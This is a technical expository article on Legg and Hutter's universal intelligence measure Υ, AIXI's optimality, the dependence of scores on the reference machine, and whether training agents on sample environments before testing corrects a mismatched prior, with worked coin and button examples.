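# Training agents before an intelligence test, and its effect on universal intelligence scores

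## How universal intelligence measures score an agent

A universal intelligence measure is a mathematical score for how well an agent does across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight given to simpler ones. AI theorists use such scores to define machine intelligence without reference to human tests, senses or culture. The best known is Υ (capital upsilon), which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter derived in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

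In theory, an idealised agent called AIXI achieves the highest Υ score. A weakness of Υ is that it measures simplicity by the length of programs on a particular computer, and different choices of computer can rank the same agents differently. One suggested remedy is to let agents train on sample environments before the test begins.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The history is everything exchanged so far. An agent, or policy, is a rule that takes any history and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions. An environment is a program that takes the history and the latest action and gives the next observation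 and reward, again possibly at random. The formalism doesn't specify what goes on inside either one, so a person pushing buttons on a keyboard would count as an agent.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 (both coins) for a correct guess and $0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, exactly one head shows half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 does as well as any agent can. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and a single head in only 18%, and an agent that keeps count will switch to guessing 2. The fair coins and the biased coins are two different environments, and the agent isn't told which one it is in.

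Comparing agents also requires a rule for weighing rewards now against rewards later. Researchers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't require choosing a rate. They allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Paying a dollar every round forever would break that limit, so the coin game must pay less over time, such as half a dollar in the first round, then a quarter, then an eighth. The value V(π, μ) of an agent π in an environment μ is its expected total reward. Under the halving payments, always guessing 1 has a value of 0.5 with the fair coins and 0.18 with the bent ones, while always guessing 2 has values of 0.25 and 0.81. Later work, such as Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), restores an explicit discount and allows a somewhat larger class of environments,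 but values still lie between 0 and 1.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The score covers all computable environments, including those that involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all carry equal weight. To weight them, Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They illustrate it with a common IQ test question, which asks how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues. The next number is 10 if the rule is "add 2", but 58 if the rule is the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which fits the first four numbers equally well. Test-setters mark 10 as correct, which implicitly rewards the use of Occam's razor. A general test should also reward it on average, so simpler environments should carry more weight.

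Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" exact. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, suggests thinking of an ordinary programming language such as C, in which one short line prints 1s for ever, while a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. To extend the idea to environments, one numbers all of them in a list that a machine can generate. K(μ) is then the length of the shortest program that outputs μ's place in the list.

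Each environment then gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. This weighting is a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some probability and gives more to those with shorter programs. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generate environments by drawing random bits until the bits form a valid program, so a program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). This procedure counts every program for an environment, not only the shortest, but the two versions of the prior agree up to a constant factor.

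Complexity differs from difficulty. An environment could take a very long program to describe and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. It would be trivially easy, but its weight would be tiny, because the prior reflects how plausible an environment is before any evidence, not how hard it is to do well there.

### The score and what it rewards

The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum over all computable environments μ

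Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) represents the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal definition, since each environment defines a goal through the rewards it gives. The sum over all μ represents the "wide range of environments", and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) applies Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight. The score depends only on how the agent behaves, not on its internal workings.

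Most agents score about as one would hope. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities, even obvious ones. A crude learner that records which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher, and one that remembers two steps back scores higher still. Specialists score low. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a high value in one environment, which has a small weight, and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg concedes that an agent that can predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111… outranks Deep Blue.

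*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that this tilt towards the simple lets environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cut-off is open to argument, because the number of environments grows with program length while the weight of each one shrinks, but the general complaint is fair. If a modest number of short programs carry much of the weight, an agent's score depends heavily on which environments have the short programs.

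Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every string. Some short candidates keep running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Practical tests can therefore only estimate Υ.

### AIXI and why it comes out on top

AIXI is Hutter's answer to the question of what a perfect general agent would do. Legg builds it in two steps. Take first an agent that knows the true environment μ. At each turn it looks through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward from there on. It performs perfectly in μ, but only because its designer gave it the answer. Hutter's move was to replace the unknown μ with a mixture ξ (xi) of all computable environments, each with its weight under the universal prior:

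ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν

AIXI plans using this mixture, and it learns even though its formula never changes. As the history grows, Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, shifts weight from environments that predicted the history badly to those that predicted it well.

The proof that AIXI attains the maximum of Υ is short. Imagine a lottery that draws an environment μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and then runs the agent in it. (The weights add up to less than 1, so let the remaining draws pay nothing.) The agent's expected reward in the lottery is the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), which is Υ(π) term by term. But an agent that cannot see the draw is in exactly the position of an agent that faces the mixture ξ. Therefore

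Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

for every policy π. AIXI is by definition the policy with the largest V(π, ξ), so it also has the largest Υ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same derivation and calls the result unsurprising, given that the score simply is the agent's value in the mixture.

AIXI is optimal on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, but AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment. No agent could. For example, one environment might have two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward for ever and the other to none, with no way back. A second environment might have the doors swapped, so no policy can be sure of choosing the good door in both.

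AIXI is also incomputable, though computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. Leike and Hutter show this with a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps. If k is large enough, the discounted rewards after step k barely affect the score.

The proof requires the ξ inside AIXI and the ξ inside the test to be the same mixture, so both must use the same reference machine, class of environments and treatment of delay. Hibbard (2014) likewise states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI has the maximum possible intelligence if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

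### What happens when the reference machine changes

Kolmogorov complexity has a well-known defence against the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary. Take two universal machines, U and U′. Because U′ is universal, some program q lets it simulate U. Put q in front of any program for U and the result runs on U′, so

K on U′ ≤ K on U + c

where c is the length of q. A simulator in the other direction gives a similar bound the other way. The constant does not depend on the string, and Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines. This is the invariance theorem. For many purposes it is all one needs: if the string is a billion bits long, a few hundred bits more or less hardly matter. It also protects prediction. As Leike and Hutter explain, a predictor that uses the universal prior on a deterministic computable sequence makes a number of errors bounded by a multiple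 of the sequence's complexity, so a change of machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes.

The theorem is much less reassuring when applied to Υ, because Υ uses complexity as an exponent. A difference of c bits in program length changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c. Ten bits change the weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text, change it by a factor of about 10^30.

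Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. In a made-up example, environment A has a complexity of 5 bits and environment B has a complexity of 10 bits, so their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024. Agent X earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, agent Y earns 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, and the two do equally well everywhere else. Together, A and B add about 0.028 to X's score and 0.004 to Y's, so X ranks higher. On another machine, A has a complexity of 10 bits and B has a complexity of 5. Y now ranks higher, although neither agent has changed and no environment's complexity has changed by more than five bits.

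Legg and Veness point out that a reference machine resembling Lisp would favour environments with compact descriptions as lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules. A maliciously chosen reference machine can distort scores far more. Hibbard showed that for any single environment there is a reference machine on which every agent's score depends almost entirely on that environment. Leike and Hutter proved that even AIXI can score close to the minimum when its reference machine differs from the test's.

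In 2007, Legg and Hutter wrote that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, and suggested keeping to machines with few states and symbols. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make only a minor difference for highly intelligent agents, but they offered no proof. Attempts to single out one natural machine have not succeeded. Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of universal machines based on how easily they simulate each other, and found that none exists.

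Another option is to choose the bias deliberately. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, mention replacing K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program for μ when the machine can draw on background knowledge D, such as Wikipedia. This changes the test's weights to suit the world, whereas training before the test changes only the agent.

### Learning within an environment and across environments

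Υ already takes learning into account without a training phase, because it counts reward from the agent's first action onwards, and an agent that works out its environment sooner collects more of it. In the coin game with bent coins and halving payments, an agent that guesses 2 from the start has a value of 0.81. The value falls to about 0.50 if the agent guesses 1 for one round before switching to 2, to 0.34 if it switches after two rounds, and to 0.18 if it never switches. In environments that spread their rewards over a longer time, a slow start lowers the value less, but learning faster never lowers it. Legg and Hutter intended the score to depend on how quickly an agent learns. In their view, intelligence lies in how quickly the agent adapts, because being able to deal with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and solving it eventually may take no more than trying a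 vast number of possibilities.

All of that learning happens within a single environment. The formula excludes learning across environments, because every V(π, μ) in the sum starts from an empty history. The agent keeps nothing it learned in one environment when the next begins. Legg and Hutter warned that a practical test might break this rule by accident if the examiner runs through environment programs from short to long. The agent's state would need to be reset each time, or the agent could "cheat" by learning how the examiner generates the list.

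Training before the test permits a version of what they ruled out, because it gives the agent information about the reference machine. An agent that has played a hundred sampled coin games, and found most of the coins biased towards heads, will start the next game by guessing 2. It makes this guess before learning anything about the new coins, because it has learned which environments the test tends to contain.

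Formally, the trained agent is a new policy that consists of the old rule with the training history already in its memory. It has its own Υ, which may be higher or lower than the untrained agent's. Genewein and colleagues argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method together. To compare AIXI with an already trained model, they argue, one should first condition AIXI on the same training data.

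The optimality proof implies that training cannot raise the score of an AIXI that shares the test's reference machine, because it already has the highest score any policy can have. Training can only help an agent that scores below that maximum, either because its abilities are limited or because its prior comes from a different reference machine than the test's.

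## The proposal to train agents before testing them

The case for training rests on one sentence in Legg and Veness's discussion of how to choose a reference machine. They claim that an agent as powerful as AIXI would score highly on any machine if agents could first train on samples. They offer no proof and don't specify how many samples an agent would need or what counts as a high score. They add that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents and causes serious problems in the worst case. They expect ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on a fairly natural machine to fall somewhere in between, with the machine affecting the scores but perhaps not enough to make the test useless.

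AIQ, the practical test they later built, has no training phase. It scores an agent on a single trial in each sampled program. To limit the influence of the reference machine, they chose a very simple one. They also considered a complex machine modelled on the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each challenge would come up about as often as it does in reality. They judged such machines far harder to develop. Even after their experiments, they called dependence on the reference machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with the measure.

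### Hibbard's rigged machines

The worry comes from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Legg and Veness cite his journal article, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, but the core argument also appears in a two-page conference paper of 2009 and is short enough to give in full. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, starts from any universal machine U₀ and any environment μ that an examiner might want to favour. He then builds a new machine with three rules:

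- The program "1" runs μ.
- A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halts.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever comes after them on U₀.

The new machine is still universal, because the last rule lets it run anything that U₀ can run. But μ now has a program one bit long, and so a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs n + 1 extra bits, and all their weights together come to less than 2^(−n). For every agent π, therefore,

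V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + 2^(−n)

With n = 10, everything an agent can do outside μ adds less than a thousandth of a point to its score. Suppose μ is chess. On a natural machine, Deep Blue ranks below a program that can predict only 0000… and 1111…, but here it scores close to 1/2, and hardly any agent could do better. A far more general agent that has to work out the rules of chess first would score lower than Deep Blue.

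Nobody would choose this machine by accident, but the definition of Υ allows it, so Hibbard argues that the definition needs a further constraint on machines. He suggests basing the reference machine on an ordinary numerical programming language. Numerical variables describe much of the physical world, so short programs in such a language would tend to produce environments that somewhat resemble that world.

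In the extended version of the paper (2008), Hibbard applies the construction to AIXI. One can tabulate everything that an AIXI built on an ordinary machine might do in its first few steps, then use the table to design an environment that gives AIXI no reward in those steps and gives a rival agent the full reward. If the test's machine assigns that environment the program "1", and the early steps carry most of the reward, the rival can outscore AIXI. This doesn't contradict AIXI's optimality, because AIXI and the test use different machines. AIXI loses because it has the wrong expectations about which environments are likely; its ability to learn and plan is unchanged.

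Training looks well suited to correcting this kind of failure. Nearly every randomly drawn program that runs on the rigged machine would be the environment that defeats AIXI, so an agent with a memory would encounter that environment many times before scoring began. Whether AIXI would learn to avoid the failure is a mathematical question that Legg and Veness leave open.

### Where the idea came from

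Legg and Veness attribute the idea of training to "Legg and Hutter (2007)", which their bibliography lists as the journal article *Universal Intelligence*. The article doesn't suggest training, and its passage on bias only advises keeping to simple machines.

The article's remarks on practical testing suggest the opposite. Legg and Hutter require a reset, so that the agent "cannot cheat by learning our environmental enumeration method", only when the examiner runs through the programs from short to long. They attach no such condition to their alternative, generating programs at random. Near the end of the article, they return to how a test could be built and propose a large sample of simulated environments and a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, but do not mention practice. Their survey of tests, published the same year, outlines the same procedure, also without training.

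The suggestion does appear in Chapter 4 of Legg's doctoral thesis of June 2008. The chapter repeats the article's passage on bias almost word for word, then adds that the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan had suggested, in a personal communication, allowing the agent to "maintain state between different test environments". Intelligent agents could then adapt to the test's reference machine, which would mitigate the bias. The thesis gives the idea two sentences and doesn't develop it further. Legg and Veness don't list the thesis among their references, so they probably cited the article by mistake, which would have been easy to do because the chapter is largely based on it.

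The idea also changed between 2008 and 2011. Dayan's agent learns while the examiner is already scoring it, whereas Legg and Veness have the agent learn before the test. Legg wrote only that memory would "mitigate" the bias, but Legg and Veness promise that the most powerful agents will score high on every machine, which would include Hibbard's. Neither the article nor the thesis supports this much stronger claim.

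A page after Dayan's suggestion, the thesis repeats the remark about resetting the agent, and Legg doesn't discuss how the two fit together. They can be reconciled by considering how the examiner chooses environments. If the examiner goes through a list from short to long, an agent that remembers the first thousand environments may be able to work out the next one, but only because it has learned the order of the list, which is of no use anywhere else. When environments are drawn at random, the agent learns only how often each kind turns up, which is what Dayan wanted it to learn. This distinction isn't sharp, because the list and the frequencies both come from the same reference machine, and an examiner who regards any knowledge of that machine as cheating would object to both.

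### The score of a trained agent

Neither Dayan's suggestion nor the 2011 claim comes with a formula for a trained agent's score, but Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent makes it easy to write one. An agent is a function from histories to action probabilities, and nothing requires the history to start when the test does. Let h be everything the agent did and saw in training. The trained agent π_h responds to a test history x exactly as π would respond to h followed by x:

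π_h(a | x) = π(a | hx)

The trained agent's policy π_h is a policy like any other, so the usual formula gives its score, Υ(π_h). Rewards from training don't count towards this score, because each value V(π_h, μ) includes only rewards from the first step of the test onwards.

The history h depends on luck. Chance decides which environments the examiner draws, and often what happens inside them, and the agent may also act at random. The trained score should therefore be an average. If the agent trains for m episodes, each in a newly drawn environment, define

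Υ_m(π) = E[Υ(π_h)]

where the expectation runs over all the training histories that m episodes can produce. Υ_0 is the ordinary score. No policy can exceed the maximum of Υ, so Υ_m cannot exceed it either. Training moves an agent up or down the existing scale and doesn't extend it.

A small version of the coin game shows why the average matters. Suppose the test contains only two environments, the bent coins with probability 3/4 and the fair coins with probability 1/4, and the agent makes the same guess throughout a game. Untrained, it always guesses 1, which earns 0.18 with the bent coins and 0.5 with the fair ones, for a score of 0.26. Always guessing 2 would score 0.67. Now suppose the agent trains first, then chooses the guess that suits whichever coins it met more often. (Assume that one full game is enough to identify the coins.) After one training game, it has a three-in-four chance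 of having met the bent coins and scoring 0.67. Otherwise it has met the fair coins and still scores 0.26. Its trained score Υ_1 is the average, about 0.57. After three games, the bent coins are in the majority 84% of the time, and Υ_3 is about 0.61. Training helps on average, although agents with unlucky samples gain nothing from it.

The proposal needs a technical change because Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards total at most 1, and an agent that trains in several of them can collect more than that. An AIXI built on this class of environments would give such a history probability zero under every hypothesis, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The version of the measure with an explicit discount avoids the problem because it limits each reward but not the undiscounted total.

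### Resetting the agent or letting it remember

An examiner can either wipe the agent's memory before every environment (the reset protocol) or let the agent keep what it has learned (the carry-over protocol). The average result under the reset protocol estimates Υ_0.

Carry-over gives slightly different averages depending on when scoring starts. In Dayan's version, the agent enters the first scored environment with no experience and the second with one episode of experience. If it keeps its memory through N environments, its expected average is the mean of Υ_0, Υ_1, …, Υ_(N−1), which includes the episodes before it has learned much. In Legg and Veness's version, the agent is trained before scoring starts. If the examiner returns it to its state at the end of training before each scored environment, the average estimates Υ_m alone. The difference shrinks in a long test, as long as the trained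 score eventually levels off.

The main argument for carry-over is that it gives agents equal access to the test's conventions. Every test has a reference machine, and some agents will have a prior that suits it. On a machine that resembles Lisp, an agent with a talent for lists starts with an advantage that has little to do with its general ability. Training gives other agents a chance to learn that lists are common. *Universal Intelligence* describes a similar difficulty in tests on animals. Researchers cannot explain the task to a rat, so they guide it with rewards, and the results depend on both its ability to solve the task and its ability to discover what the task is. An untrained agent measured by Υ must also discover the task from rewards, without knowing which tasks are likely.

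The dynamic test, used on humans, is a precedent for carry-over. The tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, which the subject has to use on the next problem. Legg and Hutter approve of this approach because a test of existing knowledge can underrate someone who learns well but has had little education. Their survey also covers a proposal by W. D. Smith in which an agent works through a stream of problems from a single generator and accumulates a score. They criticise the proposal on several grounds, but they don't object that the agent might learn from one problem to the next.

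Those who prefer a reset want to measure ability without preparation. If being able to handle a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, as Legg and Hutter hold, then an agent that has practised on a thousand samples owes part of its score to that experience. Supporters of a reset also want a test to be repeatable, so that a subject cannot do much better by retaking it soon afterwards. An agent that keeps its memory may well do better the second time. Carrying memory over also requires choosing m and the length of each training episode, and different choices can rank agents differently. Legg and Hutter deliberately designed Υ to avoid one such free parameter, the discount rate, and a training phase would add others.

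Hibbard noticed a similar conflict within a single environment. Scoring could start late, because an intelligent agent generally needs time to learn a new environment, or at the first step, because speed of learning is part of intelligence. A training phase raises the same issue for the whole test. If the training is long, a slow learner can catch up with a fast one before the test starts, and the test may no longer distinguish them.

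A weakness of the argument from preparation is that a reset removes what the agent has learned but leaves what its designers built in. A designer who knows that the test's reference machine favours lists can write an agent that expects lists, and Legg and Veness point out that this would be the quickest way to raise its score. AIXI built with the test's own reference machine is the extreme case. Every agent enters the test with some expectations, so the reset protocol cannot measure pure ability either, because the score also reflects the designer's luck or foresight.

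If the trained score levels off as m grows, an agent with enough training will score about the same on a second attempt as on the first. The objection about repeatability then applies only to training phases that are too short.

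## How training corrects a learner's mismatched prior

Legg and Veness predict that a strong enough learner's trained score will level off near the top of the scale on any reference machine, however badly the learner's prior suits that machine. Older theorems supply most of the argument they left out. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the universal prior in the 1960s, proved one about predictors, and Hutter later proved one about agents. Both concern a learner that faces a single environment for ever, and a test with training can be treated as such a case. Neither theorem was about training phases, so the application to training is this report's own, as is the arithmetic in the examples.

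### The whole test as one environment

Nothing in the definition of an environment prevents its program from running other programs inside itself. Consider one that works like this:

1. It draws random bits until they form a valid program for the test's reference machine.
2. It runs that program as an environment for a fixed number of steps, passing the agent's actions in and the observations and rewards out.
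3. It discards the program and goes back to step 1.

An agent that trains on sampled environments and keeps its memory is acting in a single compound environment, which consists of repeated episodes in those samples. The scored episode is the next episode in that sequence.

The practical test that Legg and Veness built already runs each sampled program for a fixed number of steps and discards any that computes for too long before answering. With the same safeguard, an ordinary computer program can carry out the whole loop. The compound environment is therefore computable, and every universal prior gives it some weight, whichever reference machine the prior comes from. (The time limits mean that the test measures a slightly truncated version of Υ, as any practical test must.)

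The size of that weight depends on how many bits the loop takes to describe on the learner's own machine. The description needs a simulator for the test's machine, which is the constant c of the invariance theorem. It also needs the loop itself, the episode length and the time limit, which together take some further number of bits d. So

K(compound environment) ≤ c + d

where K is measured on the learner's machine. Only c depends on how exotic the test's machine is. Legg and Veness's own reference machine is based on BF, a programming language with eight symbols, each of which translates into one short fragment of C. A learner whose prior comes from a C-like machine could hold the translation table in fewer than a hundred characters. Suppose that the complete description comes to 1,000 bits.

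Even a predictor that knew the compound environment perfectly couldn't know which program comes next. It would start each episode with only the probabilities of the possible programs and update them by Bayes' rule as the episode went on. Those starting probabilities are the test's universal prior. A learner that has come to predict the compound environment well has therefore acquired that prior, and in a new episode it behaves like a learner built on the test's own machine.

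### What the mismatch costs a predictor

The simplest case is a test that rewards an agent for predicting sequences it cannot influence. Write everything the test sends out as a string of bits. Let μ be the true distribution of the string, and let ξ be the learner's universal mixture. Before each bit, both give a probability that it will be 0. Square the difference between the two probabilities, average over the strings that μ can produce, and add up the results over the whole infinite sequence. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

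total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ)

The sequence never ends, but the total error stays finite.

In Legg's outline of the proof, the total error of any predictor ξ is at most half the average value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), where x is the string seen so far. This logarithm is large when ξ gives a low probability to a string that μ makes likely. A universal mixture limits the logarithm because it is a weighted sum that includes μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so ξ(x) is never below 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x). The ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore at most 2^(K(μ)) and its logarithm at most K(μ) · ln 2, which gives the bound of (K(μ) · ln 2)/2 on the total error.

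Now let μ be the compound environment. After m episodes the total is still at most 0.35 · (c + d), so

average excess error per episode ≤ 0.35 · (c + d) / m

"Excess" means the error relative to a predictor that uses the test's prior from the start, not relative to perfect prediction. With a 1,000-bit description, the total excess error is at most 347. That averages to at most about 0.035 per episode over 10,000 episodes, or 0.0035 over 100,000.

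The main reason to expect training to work is that this bound grows only linearly with the number of bits of mismatch, whereas an environment's weight in Υ can change exponentially. A mismatch of a hundred bits can change that weight by a factor of about 10^30 in an untrained score, but it adds at most 35 to the learner's total error over all training episodes.

The constant that a change of machine adds to a universal predictor's error bound can still be large. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may be big enough to rule out any guarantee after a fixed amount of data. Hibbard's rigged machine adds a fairly small constant. For a learner whose prior comes from the ordinary machine underneath, c is little more than the length of the description of the favoured environment and of the number n. If that environment is chess, the description has to include the rules of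 chess and whatever opponent the examiner has written.

How fast the average falls also depends on what the test counts. The thesis gives a bound for outright mistakes, in which the excess is at most

1.39 · K(μ) + √(5.55 · E · K(μ))

where E is the number of mistakes that a fully informed predictor would expect to make. If the test is so noisy that even this predictor errs once per episode, E grows with m and the second term grows with the square root of m. For a 1,000-bit description, the bound is then 0.88 extra mistakes per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.08 over a million. The square-root term comes only from bits that are close to a fair coin toss. Where the true probabilities stay well away from one half, the term disappears, and the total number of extra mistakes is finite as well.

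Both bounds limit only the sum of the errors across episodes, so a learner could still predict well for a thousand episodes and badly in the scored one. An examiner can address this by choosing at random when to stop training. If each of the first N episodes is equally likely to be the scored one, the expected excess error in that episode is at most 0.35 · (c + d) / N, because it equals the average excess error over all N episodes.

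No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but a weaker guarantee holds for a computable predictor based on the speed prior, which penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. This predictor's excess mistakes can keep growing, but only with the logarithm of the length of the data, plus a square-root term like the one above. The guarantee covers sequences whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. The compound environment should qualify, since the work needed for one episode, though enormous, doesn't increase from one episode to the next. So a computable learner's average excess should also vanish, though more slowly.

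### From prediction to action

A predictor sees the same sequence whatever it predicts, so it learns even from its mistakes, but what an agent sees depends on its actions. Leike's thesis shows that a Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but gets no evidence about the actions it never tries. Solomonoff's bound therefore cannot guarantee that the agent will find the best action.

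Even when the agent does search, a mismatched prior can do far more harm than it does in prediction. Legg gives the example of N buttons, one of which always gives a reward while the others never do. Suppose there are 1,024 buttons and the test's machine favours this environment, with the same good button every time. Identifying that button takes ten bits, which in prediction would add about 3.5 to the total squared error. An agent without any hint has to try the buttons one by one, and will press about 512 wrong ones on average. In this example, the number of wrong presses grows as 2 to the power of the number of bits, and no general agent can avoid this.

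A teacher could shorten the agent's search by pointing to the button. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) compares AIXI to a child born with almost no knowledge of the world, and writes that it would need a guiding teacher and suitable training sequences early on. Legg and Veness's samples come from the test's distribution, in no helpful order, so the agent has to do the whole search itself.

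A long-run result still holds for agents that act. Hutter calls an agent self-optimising in an environment if its expected future reward, as a share of the reward still available, converges to that of the best informed agent. His theorem, as Legg states it, is that if at least one agent is self-optimising in every environment of some class, then so is the Bayesian agent whose mixture covers that class. The theorem also holds if that one agent is replaced by a sequence of different agents that take over from one another.

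The proof compares agents by their shortfall in an environment, which is the difference between the best possible value there and the agent's own. The Bayesian agent maximises its average value over the mixture, so its average shortfall is no larger than that of any other policy. If some policy has a shortfall that shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, the Bayesian agent's average shortfall shrinks to zero too. The true environment is part of that average, and its weight doesn't shrink to zero as evidence comes in, so the Bayesian agent's shortfall there must also shrink to zero.

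The theorem is useful only for classes in which some agent can succeed everywhere. Environments with permanent traps rule that out, as the example of the two unmarked doors showed. Restarts make the traps temporary. In the compound environment, an agent that opens the wrong door earns nothing for the rest of the episode, and then the loop draws a new program. If the good door is on the left in 70% of the draws, the agent can learn this over many episodes and then always go left. It will still choose wrongly 30% of the time, but so will the best possible agent.

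Legg formalizes this reasoning in his thesis. He defines a repeated strategic game as an environment divided into episodes of equal length, where earlier episodes don't affect the current one. An example is repeated chess against an opponent who doesn't remember past games. He then treats all the actions in an episode as a single action, which turns the game into a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of levers with unknown average payouts. An agent can learn to solve such a problem because a bad pull has no lasting effect.

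The compound environment fits this definition if Legg's levers are changed from fixed sequences of actions to complete plans, which give an action for every possible course of events. This change is needed because a good agent reacts to what it observes during the episode. The number of levers is then finite, but far too large for any agent to try them one at a time. With two actions, two possible responses and ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences of actions and 2^1023 plans. A Bayesian learner doesn't need to try each plan, because it learns about many plans at once from each episode, but the theorem doesn't include a rate of improvement.

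The original statement of the theorem was also somewhat unclear about which histories it covers. Leike's thesis attributes much confusion to this and gives a stricter version, in which the comparison policies must do well starting from the history the Bayesian agent actually produced, not from one of their own. In a test with restarts, they can do this by ignoring the past, exploring afresh for some number of episodes and then settling on the best plan they found. The reward lost to exploration becomes negligible only if the agent looks further and further ahead as time goes on. An agent with a fixed horizon may never expect exploration to gain more reward than it loses.

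The argument holds for a Bayesian agent that has a growing horizon and whose hypotheses are all the tests of this kind, one for each possible reference machine. The agent can start with any nonzero weights on these hypotheses. In the long run, it does as well in each test as an agent built for that test.

AIXI is a different case, because its hypotheses include every computable environment, including those with traps. Hutter writes only that "a variant" of AIXI is self-optimising. Legg and Veness describe AIXI as converging to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, which is more than the theorem proves. They may have thought their claim about training followed directly.

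A Thompson sampling agent comes closer to fulfilling the claim. It picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment to which its prior gives any weight. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, the average reward it loses per step goes to zero as well. The compound environment meets this condition for an agent whose horizon grows, but more slowly than time, because no mistake affects later episodes.

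A Thompson sampler with a universal prior from any reference machine will therefore eventually average as much reward per episode as the best policy for the test. So at least one very powerful agent behaves as Legg and Veness said AIXI would. The proof doesn't establish how many episodes this takes.

### A two-button example

In a very small example test, each episode consists of one action, pressing "left" or "right". The correct button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, so either press reveals which button was correct. On the test's machine, the program that makes "right" correct is drawn 90% of the time.

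The Bayesian learner considers two hypotheses. "Right" is correct 90% of the time under the true hypothesis and 10% under the false one. The learner's prior comes from a different machine and gives the true hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024, a mismatch of ten bits, and the false hypothesis the rest. Without training, the learner presses "left" and scores 0.1.

The odds in favour of the true hypothesis multiply by nine each time "right" is correct and divide by nine each time "left" is correct. The learner starts at odds of 1 to 1,023, so the odds must grow by a factor of more than 1,023 before it favours the true hypothesis. A lead of three correct answers for "right" gives a factor of only 729, while a lead of four gives 6,561. The learner therefore switches to "right" once that button has been correct four more times than "left".

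After four training episodes, the learner has switched to "right" only if "right" was correct every time, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Its expected score is then 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1, or about 0.62. After ten episodes, it needs at least seven in favour of "right" to have switched. This happens 98.7% of the time, giving an expected score of 0.89.

The table compares this learner with three simpler agents. Two of them always press the same button. The third, the copier, presses whichever button was correct in the previous episode, and starts with "left".

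| Training episodes | Bayesian learner | Copier | Always right | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
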